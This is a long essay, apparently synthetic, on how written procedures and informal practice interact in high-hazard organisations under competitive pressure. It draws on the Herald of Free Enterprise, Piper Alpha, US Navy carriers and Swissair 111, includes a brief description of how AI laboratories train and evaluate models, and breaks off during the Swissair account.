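# Written procedures and informal practice in high-hazard organisations under competitive pressure

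## What written procedures and informal practice are

A high-hazard organisation is one whose ordinary work can cause many deaths, or comparable harm, if it goes wrong. Nuclear power stations, airlines, oil platforms and chemical plants are the usual examples. People in these organisations work partly by written procedure and partly by habit, memory and word of mouth. Safety researchers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about how this mixture affects the risk of accidents. Some blame departures from the written rules, while others think skilled people who adapt the rules keep operations safe more often than they endanger them. Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence companies, which work fast and compete with close rivals.

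*Special characteristics of safety critical organizations* (Oedewald and Reiman, 2007) draws on interviews with safety managers at Finnish companies and staff at nuclear plants. Oedewald and Reiman treat safety as the precondition for a safety-critical organisation's existence, as profit is for an ordinary business. But safety-critical organisations usually have to make a profit too, and Oedewald and Reiman observe that a company in serious financial difficulty will struggle to invest in safety and may even consider ignoring some regulations.

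### Kinds of rule

A written procedure is a recorded instruction that sets out what people must do, who must do it, and in what order or under what conditions. Some procedures leave a great deal open and some leave almost nothing. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, sort rules on this basis:

- A goal rule fixes an outcome and leaves the means to the people doing the work. It can be as definite as a cap of 200 tons of mercury a year from a factory, or as loose as "drive safely".
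- A process rule fixes how people must arrive at a decision, for example by assessing the risks before any new task and controlling whatever they find.
- An action rule prescribes the behaviour itself: everyone on the construction site wears an approved hard hat. Even here somebody has to settle who does the approving and whether the site includes the office.

Action rules are easy to check, since an inspector can see that a machine guard is in place without waiting for an accident. They also suit emergencies, when nobody has time to deliberate, and work in which many people must predict one another's actions (which side of the road to drive on, for instance). But the more narrowly an organisation prescribes behaviour, the more rules it needs and the more exceptions it meets, and Hale and colleagues warn that obeying the rule in an exceptional case may be dangerous. Accidents in which nobody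 broke a rule tend to lead to more action rules. Goal and process rules have fewer exceptions, but they work only if people have the time, competence and authority to turn them into behaviour.

Hale and colleagues point out that someone always has to formulate the action rule, so a thin rulebook does not mean less rule-making. If the company has not formulated the rule, the worker facing the risk does so on the spot, and usually no record survives.

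In a chapter for Australian safety professionals, Provan and Rae (2019) describe purposes of procedures besides instruction, including setting hard boundaries, coordinating work and storing what an organisation has learned. The consequences of departing from a procedure depend partly on which purpose it serves. A mechanic can endanger colleagues by ignoring a rule they rely on to coordinate work, but ignoring a helpful hint may have no consequences.

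### Kinds of informal practice

Informal practice is how people actually do the work when they rely on habit, verbal agreement, skill or workarounds. Much of it is tacit skill, which practised people cannot fully put into words. The psychologist James Reason remarks in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that there is no point in writing procedures to tell a skilled tradesperson how to use a screwdriver.

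A workaround is an improvised way past an obstacle that the procedure did not foresee. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) gives the example of aircraft mechanics, who may lack the right tool or part, or have half an hour to turn round an aircraft with many faults. Supervisors believe a signature means that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite the shortages. As long as flights remain safe, supervisors have no reason to discover the difference.

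Verbal handover is a conversation in which one person or shift tells the next the state of the work. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes shift changes as a particularly vulnerable time. At a nuclear reprocessing plant, one shift presumed that a tank held only watery layers and pumped out floating radioactive solids along with the liquid. The failure of communication between the shifts contributed to the contamination of a nearby beach.

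Some informal practice is custom, a method that a group uses because it always has. Before the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988, which killed 35 people, it had become routine for maintenance staff not to use the prescribed method for certain tasks. HSE notes that newcomers to such a group may not realise that they are learning the wrong method.

Informal practice can be written down. According to Reason, workers in many heavily proceduralised industries keep private accounts of how to do each job, often known as "black books", and pass them on to new members of the group. A survey at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England found that 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used them. Reported use of the official procedures was 80 per cent for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, 30 per cent for problem-solving and 10 per cent for maintenance. Reason obtained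 these figures through personal communication, so they deserve some caution, but the share of managers is striking. In practice, a written procedure differs from a black book in that the organisation has approved the text and undertaken to keep it correct.

### Who decides, and who remembers

Three further terms describe how authority and knowledge can slip out of the written system.

Command is fragmented when authority over one hazard is divided among people or firms so that nobody clearly decides for the whole. During a refinery shutdown, for example, one contractor might control the scaffolding, another the welding, and the owner the gas supply. Each can stop only its own crew, not the whole job.

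Informal authority is the power to make decisions that comes from seniority, reputation or closeness to leaders rather than from an assigned role. For example, a fitter with thirty years on the site says a pump is fit to restart, and a new supervisor signs the form, even though only the supervisor has the assigned power to refuse.

Reliance on memory means depending on people to recall steps, warnings or the state of equipment that are not written down. In a case from HSE, an experienced tanker driver stopped to answer a telephone, then came back and drove away with the hose still connected, releasing about a tonne of flammable liquid.

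Expertise alone does not fix these weaknesses. HSE also describes a tunnel collapse at a site where the organisation had counted one person's experience as a safety control. That person had no reliable instrument for detecting when the tunnel was becoming unstable, and so lacked the information needed to apply their expertise.

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. Stop authority is a recognised right to halt work without first having to convince others that it should stop.

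### Errors, violations and competitive pressure

After an accident, it matters a good deal whether the person involved meant to depart from the procedure. HSE defines an error as an unintended action or decision that deviates from an accepted standard and leads to an undesirable outcome. The tanker driver's error was a lapse of memory. A slip is a failure in carrying out an action. In one case, a chemist transposed two figures, so a reaction ran with only 70 per cent of the base it required, and the explosion destroyed the plant. A mistake is doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right. One operator ignored high-level alarms because he believed the tank could not fill so quickly. Nobody had told him that the inlet pipe was now wider.

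A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Reason, whose interest in the subject began with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, argues that people who commit violations usually intend to break the rule but not to cause harm. He gives the example of British Rail's shunters, whose rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Sometimes the coupling shackle was too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only as the wagons met. The most direct way to join them was to stand between them at that moment, despite the rule. In the last years of British Rail, several shunters a year died this way, a number Reason calls unacceptable. He concludes that a violation need not hurt anyone, but that an error made during one can be fatal.

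HSE calls violations like the shunters' situational, because the job itself makes compliance difficult. A routine violation has become the group's normal way of working. An exceptional violation is a rare risk taken when something has already gone wrong, as when the Chernobyl operators improvised to save a test they should have abandoned. Situational violations can become routine because, as Reason observes, people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier and carry on with it.

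Competitive pressure is pressure to work faster or more cheaply to avoid losing customers or investors to a rival. James Reason gives the clearest account of how it might lead people to break written procedures. As a technology matures, each accident adds a prohibition, so the range of permitted actions shrinks. The range needed to finish the work within commercial limits may not shrink, so eventually some necessary actions are forbidden. Individuals also have an incentive to break the rules, because the time saved is immediate and an accident is remote.

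Competition can also change the rules. Hale and colleagues argue that many forces push companies towards longer and more detailed rules, while the pursuit of profit pushes them towards fewer or more flexible ones. Given what they say about exceptions, having fewer or more flexible rules is not always bad for safety. But an organisation under pressure may show few violations simply because it has loosened its rules.

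There is some evidence that workers experience the conflict. In a Dutch railway study that HSE reports, 95 per cent of the workforce thought they could not finish work on time if they followed all the rules, and 80 per cent considered the rules mainly a means of pinning blame. But the survey cannot show that competition caused the time pressure, because a nationalised railway with no rivals can also run short of time.

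### Two models of what rules are for

If investigators establish that a crew broke a rule before an accident, what they can conclude from it depends on what they take rules to be. Dekker sets out two models of rules, and Hale and Borys find much the same division in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, their 2013 review of research since 1986.

In the compliance model, experts write the rules and workers follow them. A procedure is the best thought-out and therefore the safest way to do a job, and following it mostly means recognising the situation and applying the matching instruction. Hale and Borys describe this as a top-down approach, in which managers see rules as fixed, comprehensive limits on choice and violations as behaviour to suppress. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, finds the model's assumptions in the usual response to disasters,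 which is to tighten regulation. That remedy makes sense if the rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong.

In the adaptation model, rules are resources that skilled people use. Nobody can write a procedure that foresees every circumstance, so someone has to judge whether and how it applies. Dekker gives the example of the checklist that pilots complete before landing. Most of its items are mechanical and could be done by a computer, but when Dekker was writing, no airliner had a fully automated version, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities. Hale and Borys describe this as the bottom-up view, in which competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to varied conditions.

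If the compliance model is right, departures from procedure should be more common before accidents than in work that ends safely, and stricter enforcement should reduce accidents. Dekker cites a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. If the adaptation model is right, departures should be about as common on uneventful days as before accidents. Accidents should come both from adaptations that fail and from failures to adapt. Stricter enforcement should lead to more failures to adapt, because people will wait for more evidence before they depart from the procedure.

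Dekker illustrates the dilemma with the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. Dekker, relying on a newspaper's account, notes that the crew could not know how badly damaged the aircraft was or whether a quicker landing would succeed, even though the captain's decision looks like a failure to adapt. If they had rushed and crashed, people could have blamed them for abandoning the procedure.

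Counting violations in accident reports cannot settle the matter without a comparable count from ordinary work. Suppose investigators find a departure from procedure in 90 of 100 accidents. If observers also find departures in 90 of 100 uneventful jobs, departures do not distinguish accidents from ordinary work. If they find departures in only 30, departures are three times as common before accidents, which considerably strengthens the compliance model, although difficult jobs might cause both the departures and the accidents. Dekker believes the two rates are closer to equal. He cites earlier work for this but gives no counts, so the adaptation model's central empirical claim still needs support.

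Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in violating: people's expectation that they would violate, the opportunity to work another way, their sense of their own skill, and the quality of planning. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20 per cent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67 per cent. This counts against relying on punishment to secure compliance. However, people's expectation that they will break a rule is rather close to the behaviour it is supposed to predict, and the study measured violations, not accidents.

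Organisations need not adopt any one model in full. In a companion paper to their review, Hale and Borys (2013) propose that organisations monitor how people use rules and keep revising them, with the participation of those who must follow them. They present this scheme as one still to be tested in the field.

### How an AI laboratory's work runs

An AI laboratory is an organisation that develops large AI models, roughly in the following order. Engineers first train a model on very large quantities of text and other data, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then train it further in training environments, which are sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which the model improves by trial and reward. For example, the model might try to repair faulty software and be scored by automatic tests. During training and again near the end, staff and sometimes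 outside testers run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a standard score. Customers and investors compare these scores, so laboratories have commercial as well as scientific reasons to run benchmarks. In many environments and evaluations the model operates as an agent, which means it uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a long series of steps without a person approving each one. Before a release, managers weigh the results, often under a safety framework, which is the developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. They then release the model to selected customers or the public, often in stages. Separate teams may handle training, computing infrastructure, evaluation, security and the product, with several models in progress at once.

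### Four views of the mixture

Defenders of written procedures and a clear line of command hold that people under pressure forget, make assumptions and defer to one another, and that a recorded instruction with a named person in charge guards against this. Defenders of skilled informal practice answer that hazardous work constantly presents cases that no procedure covers, and that the people closest to the work handle them best. A third group is concerned with drift, in which practice under competition, and after a run of successes, moves away from the procedure by steps that each seem reasonable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for cases where people come to accept a warning sign or a departure from procedure because no disaster has followed. Critics of paper compliance worry about organisations that complete their forms while nobody is watching the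 hazard.

These views can overlap, and a single accident may seem to confirm all of them. They differ on whether departures from procedure are more common before accidents than before safe outcomes, whether competition or something else causes those departures, who should decide when a rule does not fit the case, and how much one can learn about the work from a completed record.

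## The case for written procedures and a clear line of command

Defenders of written procedures argue that even competent people's memory and attention sometimes fail, and that in a high-hazard organisation even a small failure rate may be too high. American law reflects this argument. Airline regulations require cockpit checklists that cover every item the crew must check before starting engines, taking off or landing, so that pilots do not have to rely on memory. Nuclear regulations require plant operators to have documented instructions for work that affects safety equipment, and to follow them.

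### What writing does

Suppose an operator at a chemical plant switches off a level alarm so that a technician can repair it. Someone must later switch it back on, but a disabled alarm makes no noise to remind them. If the plant has a form for the job, the operator can read this step and carry it out rather than having to remember it.

The form also has a space for a signature once the alarm is working again. A control room looks much the same whether the alarm is on or off, but a second person can notice that the space is empty. Airline crews get a similar benefit when one pilot reads the checklist aloud and the other answers, since a missing answer is hard to overlook.

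The operator who takes over at the shift change did not see anyone switch off the alarm. If the outgoing operator forgets to mention it, the night shift and the shift after that can learn of it only from a written record.

A good form names the person who may authorise the job and the person who must confirm that it is complete. In a 2018 speech, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, gave an example of what can happen when no one is named. After earlier fires on the London Underground, investigators had proposed cleaning better beneath the escalators and replacing wooden parts with metal ones. The proposals were on paper, but nobody "owned" them, as Cullen put it, and they got lost. In 1987 a lighted match fell through a wooden escalator at King's Cross station and started a disastrous fire.

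A named role and a fixed limit can also protect whoever has to refuse. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise the argument that rules are a barrier against constant pressure to do more and riskier work. A junior operator who won't run the plant without its alarm can point to the rule instead of having to win a debate about the risk. Over three months of fieldwork at a water utility, however, the researchers found that repair crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, but that procedures seldom led them to do so. If one crew could not comply with a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably meet the same obstacle. A rule may therefore do little to help workers stop a job unless the organisation also provides another way to get it done.

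Finally, a written procedure lets an outsider check the work. An auditor who has never met the operator can compare the form with the alarm panel. Cullen describes a leak of radioactive liquor that began in 2004 at the Thorp plant at Sellafield, in north-west England. Investigators found a culture that condoned ignoring alarms and not following some key operating instructions. They could tell that instructions had not been followed only because they had instructions to compare the work with. At a plant that ran purely on custom, the same conduct would have been much harder to tell from normal practice.

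### A calculation about memory

Handovers that rely on memory can lose information even when people are good at remembering. Suppose an outgoing supervisor has ten things to pass on and a 99 per cent chance of recalling each, and that forgetting one doesn't affect the chance of forgetting another. The chance of recalling all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, so roughly one handover in ten would be incomplete. A plant with two handovers a day would have about 70 incomplete ones a year.

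The independence assumption is not quite realistic, because a tired or interrupted supervisor tends to forget several things at once. If supervisors always forgot all ten items together, only one handover in a hundred would go wrong, but it would lose all ten. The average loss is one item for every ten handovers whatever the pattern.

Losses also build up across handovers, because a fact that one shift leaves out is unavailable to later shifts unless somebody rediscovers it. If the ten items must pass through five handovers, with each shift relying on what the last one said, all ten reach the final shift only about 60 per cent of the time.

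If the supervisor instead has a written list, and the two shifts reading it together catch nine out of ten of the items that memory would have lost, the failure rate per item falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and about one handover in a hundred is incomplete. A later shift can also go back to the original list and recover an item that was left out of the spoken handover. The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration, though researchers have since run trials of handover lists in hospitals. The calculation also assumes that somebody put the item on the list and that somebody reads it.

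### Who acts on the list

Defenders of procedures often point to the American nuclear navy, which combined detailed instructions with an unusually clear line of command. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led its reactor programme for more than three decades, expected crews to follow reactor procedures exactly. His office was accountable for the reactors at every stage, from design to disposal.

The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The US Navy then set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documentary proof of the materials and work in every system that keeps the sea out or helps a submarine recover from flooding. An experienced engineer's assurance is not enough. The Navy has lost one submarine at sea since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

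The record is impressive, but it can't show how much the written procedures contributed. The Navy also selected and trained its crews intensively and spent heavily. It had no commercial competitors, so delaying a submarine's departure didn't risk losing business to a rival.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry belonging to the British company Townsend Thoresen, left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes of leaving the harbour. MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary from Britain's marine accident investigators, puts the deaths at 193, five more than the formal investigation could confirm that year.

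Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, found that closing the doors was the job of the assistant bosun, who was asleep in his cabin when the ship sailed. The bosun, his immediate superior, was among the last to leave the vehicle deck but left the doors open because he did not consider closing them part of his duties.

A written instruction of 1984 made the officer in charge of loading the deck responsible for ensuring that the doors were secure. Officers had come to think it enough to see the assistant bosun at the controls, or on his way there. The chief officer, who was supervising the loading that evening, believed he had seen the assistant bosun coming, and left for the bridge. The written orders required him to take up a post there before departure, at nearly the same time as he was responsible for the doors.

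The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no instrument that showed their position. Under the company's standing orders, heads of department had to report anything that made the ship unready for sea, and the captain was to assume the ship was ready if he heard nothing. But he would also hear nothing if everyone believed that somebody else had checked. A spoken report that the doors are shut is better evidence, because a person has to go and look before making it honestly.

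The crew also worked under pressure to leave early. In 1986 a company manager at Zeebrugge had told colleagues in a memo that ships should sail fifteen minutes ahead of time, and urged them to press the first officer if he was not moving fast enough. The memo does not establish how far this pressure affected the chief officer's choice that evening.

Sheen found that the company's ships had put to sea with their doors open at least five times before. Captains had asked for indicator lights on the bridge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, management rejected one request with the note "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" Management was treating the fact that someone had been assigned the job as proof that it had been done. Cullen notes that after the sinking the company fitted the lights to its remaining ships in a few days.

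The rules on the Herald were themselves bad, though the disaster is sometimes told as a story about ignoring them. One order required an officer to be in two places at once, and another let the captain sail without positive evidence that the doors were shut. Defenders of procedures can accept this, because their remedy is a better procedure, in which one named person stays until the doors close and the ship does not move until the captain hears that they are shut. The British government chose more law. The transport secretary told Parliament that the Sheen inquiry had led to new provisions in an Act and to eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990).

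### Piper Alpha: the permit

Explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Cullen told a conference in 2013 that he had expected his inquiry into the disaster to be about hardware, but soon found that every part of it involved the management of safety (reported in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*).

The platform used a permit-to-work system, under which a crew needs a signed form before starting a job on equipment. Permits come from one central point so that jobs don't conflict (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). On 6 July two permits covered pump A, one of two pumps that moved condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One permit was for maintenance on the coupling to the pump's motor, and the pump was out of service for that work. Under the other, a crew had removed the pump's pressure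 relief valve for testing and covered the opening with a metal plate.

The crew meant to refit the valve the same day, but no crane was available. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the maintenance supervisor took the valve permit back to the control room and found the operators deep in conversation. He wrote "SUSP", for suspended, on the form and left it on the desk. There was no verbal or written handover about the valve.

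Macleod and Richardson report in *Piper Alpha* that Occidental, the company that ran the platform, had a procedure requiring maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign off each permit together. But they had to do this at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handovers. Maintenance staff took to signing the permits alone and leaving them in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits at the shift change.

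At about 21.45 the working pump, pump B, stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was out for maintenance but that work on its coupling had not begun, so bringing it back seemed reasonable. They did not know that the valve was missing from its place about eight metres above the pump and fifteen metres to one side. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade, not by location, so an operator who looked there might still have missed the right one. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) notes that nobody could have known the valve was missing without going to see. Nobody had locked the pump's isolation valves shut.

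Cullen's inquiry concluded that the operators probably started to bring pump A back into service and that condensate leaked past the plate, which nobody had fully tightened. As little as 30 kilograms, escaping over thirty seconds, may have fuelled the explosion at about 22.00. This is the most likely account, but it remains uncertain because most of the wreckage sank and no senior manager on the platform survived.

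The departures from the permit procedure on Piper Alpha that night were not unusual. IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, lists missing signatures and missing gas test results as common. Operations staff often closed permits without inspecting the site. At a US National Academies workshop, a survivor recalled going to the control room for a signature, finding nobody there, and having coffee until an operator came back. *Piper Alpha Case History*, in which AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, summarises the inquiry report, gives Cullen's verdict that staff "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure.

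Managers did not find out about the problems with the permits. According to IChemE, the lead safety operator monitored the permits and reported no problems, and management did no independent review. Because managers heard no complaints, they assumed the system was working, the same mistake that the Herald's standing orders made part of every departure.

### Piper Alpha: the connected platforms

The pump explosion on Piper Alpha need not have destroyed the whole platform. Piper shared an oil export line with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. When the line broke on Piper, the platform's emergency valve apparently failed to close tightly. Claymore and Tartan kept pumping oil towards the shore, and some of it took the easier route back to Piper. Macleod and Richardson explain that this oil fed a large pool fire beneath the gas pipelines.

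Macleod and Richardson believe Piper was doomed once the first gas line, from Tartan, burst at about 22.20. On their timings, anyone trying to save it by cutting off the oil had roughly twenty minutes from the first explosion. Tartan did not stop producing oil until about 22.40, and Claymore did not stop until about 23.00.

Macleod and Richardson attribute much of the delay to the loss of communications, since the first explosions wrecked Piper's radio room. A teaching handout from Road Safety Education Victoria cites pressure to maintain production, but it is short and a weak source for what managers were thinking. Command was also fragmented. Occidental ran Piper and Claymore, Texaco ran Tartan, and Total operated another gas line that passed through Piper. Each platform had its own manager, and none of them commanded the others, even though all of their pipes carried the same hazard.

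Defenders of procedures would have settled the matter in advance, perhaps with a rule telling each manager to shut the oil line at once on seeing a fire on a connected platform or losing contact with it. The manager would then need no radio link, no permission and no estimate of how bad the fire was. Such a rule would sometimes stop production for a false alarm. It is less clear whether it would have saved Piper. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines would probably have made a difference, but that the gas lines held far too much gas for anyone to empty them in time. Piper also had no subsea valves to isolate the gas lines. Management had rejected these valves as impractical, even though consultants had warned in 1986 that a prolonged gas fire would be almost impossible to fight.

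### Do inquiries find broken rules because they look for them?

In every complicated workplace, people follow some rules imperfectly. After a disaster, investigators who have months to work and know the outcome can compare each action with the rulebook, and they will usually find a mismatch. Nobody holds a 180-day inquiry like Cullen's into a night when the pump restarted safely. So a long record of inquiries that found violations might reflect how inquiries work more than what causes accidents.

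Defenders can fairly reply that, in these two cases, people had noticed the faults beforehand. Ferry captains had asked for indicator lights before the accident. On Piper Alpha, a rigger died in September 1987, ten months before the fire, after a night shift improvised a lifting job without the extra permit it needed and without enough information from the day shift. A board of inquiry investigated the death but did not examine the quality of the handover, and Cullen found that the actions that followed had no lasting effect. Hindsight cannot explain evidence that existed before the event, but it can affect which evidence people remember, because many platforms with untidy permits never had a fire.

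They can also point to how the broken rule on Piper contributed to the accident. The rule was meant to ensure that the next shift knew what state the equipment was in, and the next shift acted without knowing it. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* even claims that the initial leak would never have occurred if staff had implemented the permit system properly.

I doubt that the claim can be quite so firm.

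"Properly" covers several conditions here, because Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not comply with it, that they were not adequately trained in it and that nobody monitored it. The procedure allowed permits to be filed by trade and required no locks, so some of the danger would have remained even if everyone had followed it perfectly. Still, the valve permit recorded that pump A was not ready for operation, and an operator who had read it would have had good reason not to start the pump.

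Dekker's point about ordinary work raises a harder objection. If Piper's crews routinely departed from the procedure, they also did so on hundreds of nights when nothing happened. Defenders can answer that skipping a safeguard does no harm until something else goes wrong, as when a permit is left on a desk, the other pump fails and somebody wants the equipment back in service.

Similar rates of violation on good days and bad days do not show that a rule is useless, at least where nearly everyone breaks it. Suppose crews skip the joint inspection on 19 days out of 20, and that the inspection would have prevented every accident. Skipping then precedes 100 per cent of accidents and occurs on 95 per cent of all days. Similar rates don't show that the rule works, either. Testing that requires comparing crews who follow the procedure with similar crews who do not, which no inquiry into a single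 disaster can do.

After the Piper Alpha inquiry, one speaker in a Commons debate of March 1991 argued that a regulator could not write minutely detailed rules for every situation offshore, and that trying to would obstruct better techniques (Hansard, 1991). The speaker said operators should assess their own hazards, put controls in place and monitor them, while the regulator probes the assessments and tests the results. Macleod and Richardson draw a similar lesson from Cullen's report: an audit has to cover what people actually do, as well as what they are meant to do or say they do. On Piper Alpha, that would have meant watching what happened to the permits in the control room at the end of a shift.

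## The case for skilled informal practice

The daily permit routine on Piper Alpha was quite different from the written one. Defenders of skilled informal practice expect such a gap in any workplace, including safe ones, because no procedure covers every case. They argue that an organisation that finds a gap should learn why people work that way before ordering them to stop.

### Work as imagined and work as done

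The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made an influential version of the argument in 1987. In her example, a canoeist may plan a route from above the rapids, but once in the water, getting through depends on skill in responding to the current. The plan is still worth making because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill. The adaptation model treats procedures the same way, and Dekker calls them a "resource for action", a phrase he borrows from Suchman.

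Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguishes "work as imagined", the job as managers and rule-writers believe it happens, from "work as done", the job as people do it with the time, tools and staff they have. He attributes the gap less to indiscipline than to writing rules in advance for conditions that keep changing. People also have to trade thoroughness against efficiency, and the rules rarely cover how to do that.

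A work-to-rule is a form of industrial action in which staff follow every rule to the letter, so the work slows down or stops. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), a study of British road maintenance crews, gives an example of a rule that could have this effect. The company required electricians to work in pairs, and a construction manager wondered what should happen when one of them went to the toilet. Under a work-to-rule, the other would stop and wait, though on an ordinary day he might well finish the job.

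Working to rule is effective only because normal output depends on departures from the rules, and both sides know it. It is weaker evidence about safety. Workers can choose the most obstructive reading of each rule, and doing the job safely may account for some of the lost output. Finding out whether the usual departures are safe would require comparing accidents during the dispute with accidents before it.

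### Authority on the flight deck

Much of the evidence for this view comes from research on high-reliability organisations, those that researchers judged to have far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. In the 1980s a group based at the University of California, Berkeley, studied three of them: an electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe the carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They followed two ships, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under a total of four captains, through training and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier. The team observed the work and talked to people of every rank. They called their conclusions preliminary.

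A carrier's crew, many of them young and inexperienced, launches and lands aircraft on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live weapons. On paper the ship has a steep hierarchy, and the researchers often saw it run by formal orders, as they had expected, but not in flight operations. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing, in person and by telephone, about how to divide aircraft and time among missions, training and maintenance. A superior settled the matter by direct order only in the rare cases when they deadlocked.

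On the deck, events can move too fast for anyone to send a question up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority to suspend flight operations at once, and in the right circumstances has a duty to do so. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

A senior officer suggested to the researchers that the ship had several patterns of authority, which people used on top of the formal organisation as the task required. La Porte and Paula Consolini developed this idea in a 1991 paper that, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, set the agenda for the field. When the tempo rises, decisions move from the person with the highest rank to the person who knows most about the problem, and they move back when it falls. Psych Safety adds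 that this works only if people of lower status can speak and act on what they notice.

Rank still matters even when it does not determine who makes a decision. Rochlin and colleagues think the stable hierarchy made informal cooperation easier, and they rarely saw officers hoard information or undermine one another. The sailor's power to stop operations on the deck is also less informal than it looks, because the Navy grants it and protects those who use it. Defenders of a clear line of command could therefore cite it as an example of the kind of rule they support.

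### How crews keep knowledge

Nearly the whole crew of a carrier changes every forty months or so, and about half the officers leave each year. An organisation that relies on memory ought to forget a great deal at that rate. Rochlin and colleagues identify three reasons why the carriers did not:

- Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spend long careers in one trade and move among similar ships.
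- Many officers have served on other carriers, though in different jobs.
- People come and go continuously, even during a deployment, so newcomers always find experienced colleagues aboard.

All of this depends on constant teaching. A typical lieutenant commander is learning the present job, training juniors and preparing for the next post at the same time. Lessons spread through the fleet partly as "sea stories". The researchers even attribute some of the safety record to turnover. They argue that it guards against complacency, because new officers question old methods and the chiefs have to defend them.

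The same channels can pass on useless habits. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, repeats an old story about a gun drill with one step that nobody could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses. Turnover also does direct harm, since individual improvements often disappear before anyone else adopts them.

Crews also need practice to keep their skill. The Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They managed it, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

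### How much the Navy writes down

Dekker cites the carriers as an example of very safe work done entirely without procedures. The study does not support so strong a claim. One passage he quotes is about the years after 1946, when crews had to fit jets and angled decks into their existing routines without a book to follow. Another is about how each job fits into the whole operation of a particular ship, which nobody had written down systematically.

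Rochlin and colleagues report that manuals covered individual tasks in detail and that standard operating procedures were often unusually robust. The Navy's flying rules identified actions that had ended badly before. Crews changed a proven method only after a unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement. The manuals lacked an explanation of how to make everything run smoothly together. One senior chief said of the written guidance, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it."

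Landing an aircraft on a carrier takes both a set routine and skill. Cables across the deck catch the aircraft's hook, and crews below must set the four engines that brake the cables for the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words and listen for departures from the expected routine, which they could not do if every landing crew had its own.

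By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. A million settings without a loss is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three losses per million. The researchers estimated about one serious error per million, based on the recollections of experienced crew across the fleet. Errors that somebody caught in time would be the best evidence for the value of skilled listeners, but crews did not record them, so nobody knows how many there were.

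### Swissair 111

Crews have much less time to argue during an emergency in the air than when planning a day's flying. Dekker's main example is Swissair 111, an airliner whose captain reportedly kept to the checklists while the co-pilot wanted to descend faster. Dekker calls the crew's dilemma a double bind.

The official inquiry gives a fuller picture of the choice. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the crew smelled something odd on 2 September 1998, about 53 minutes after leaving New York, and put it down to the air conditioning. The main events followed quickly:

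| Time since the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 min 37 s | The crew make an urgency call and ask to divert |
| 4 min 58 s | They choose Halifax |
| 10 min 16 s | They decide to dump fuel before landing |
| 13 min 31 s | The autopilot disconnects and systems begin to fail |
| 14 min 4 s | They declare an emergency |
| 15 min 3 s | The flight recorders stop |
| 20 min 40 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

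The runway was 30 nautical miles away when the controller first directed the pilots towards it, and the aircraft was still at about 21,000 feet, so they needed more distance to lose height. They then agreed to turn south, away from the airport, to dump fuel over the sea.

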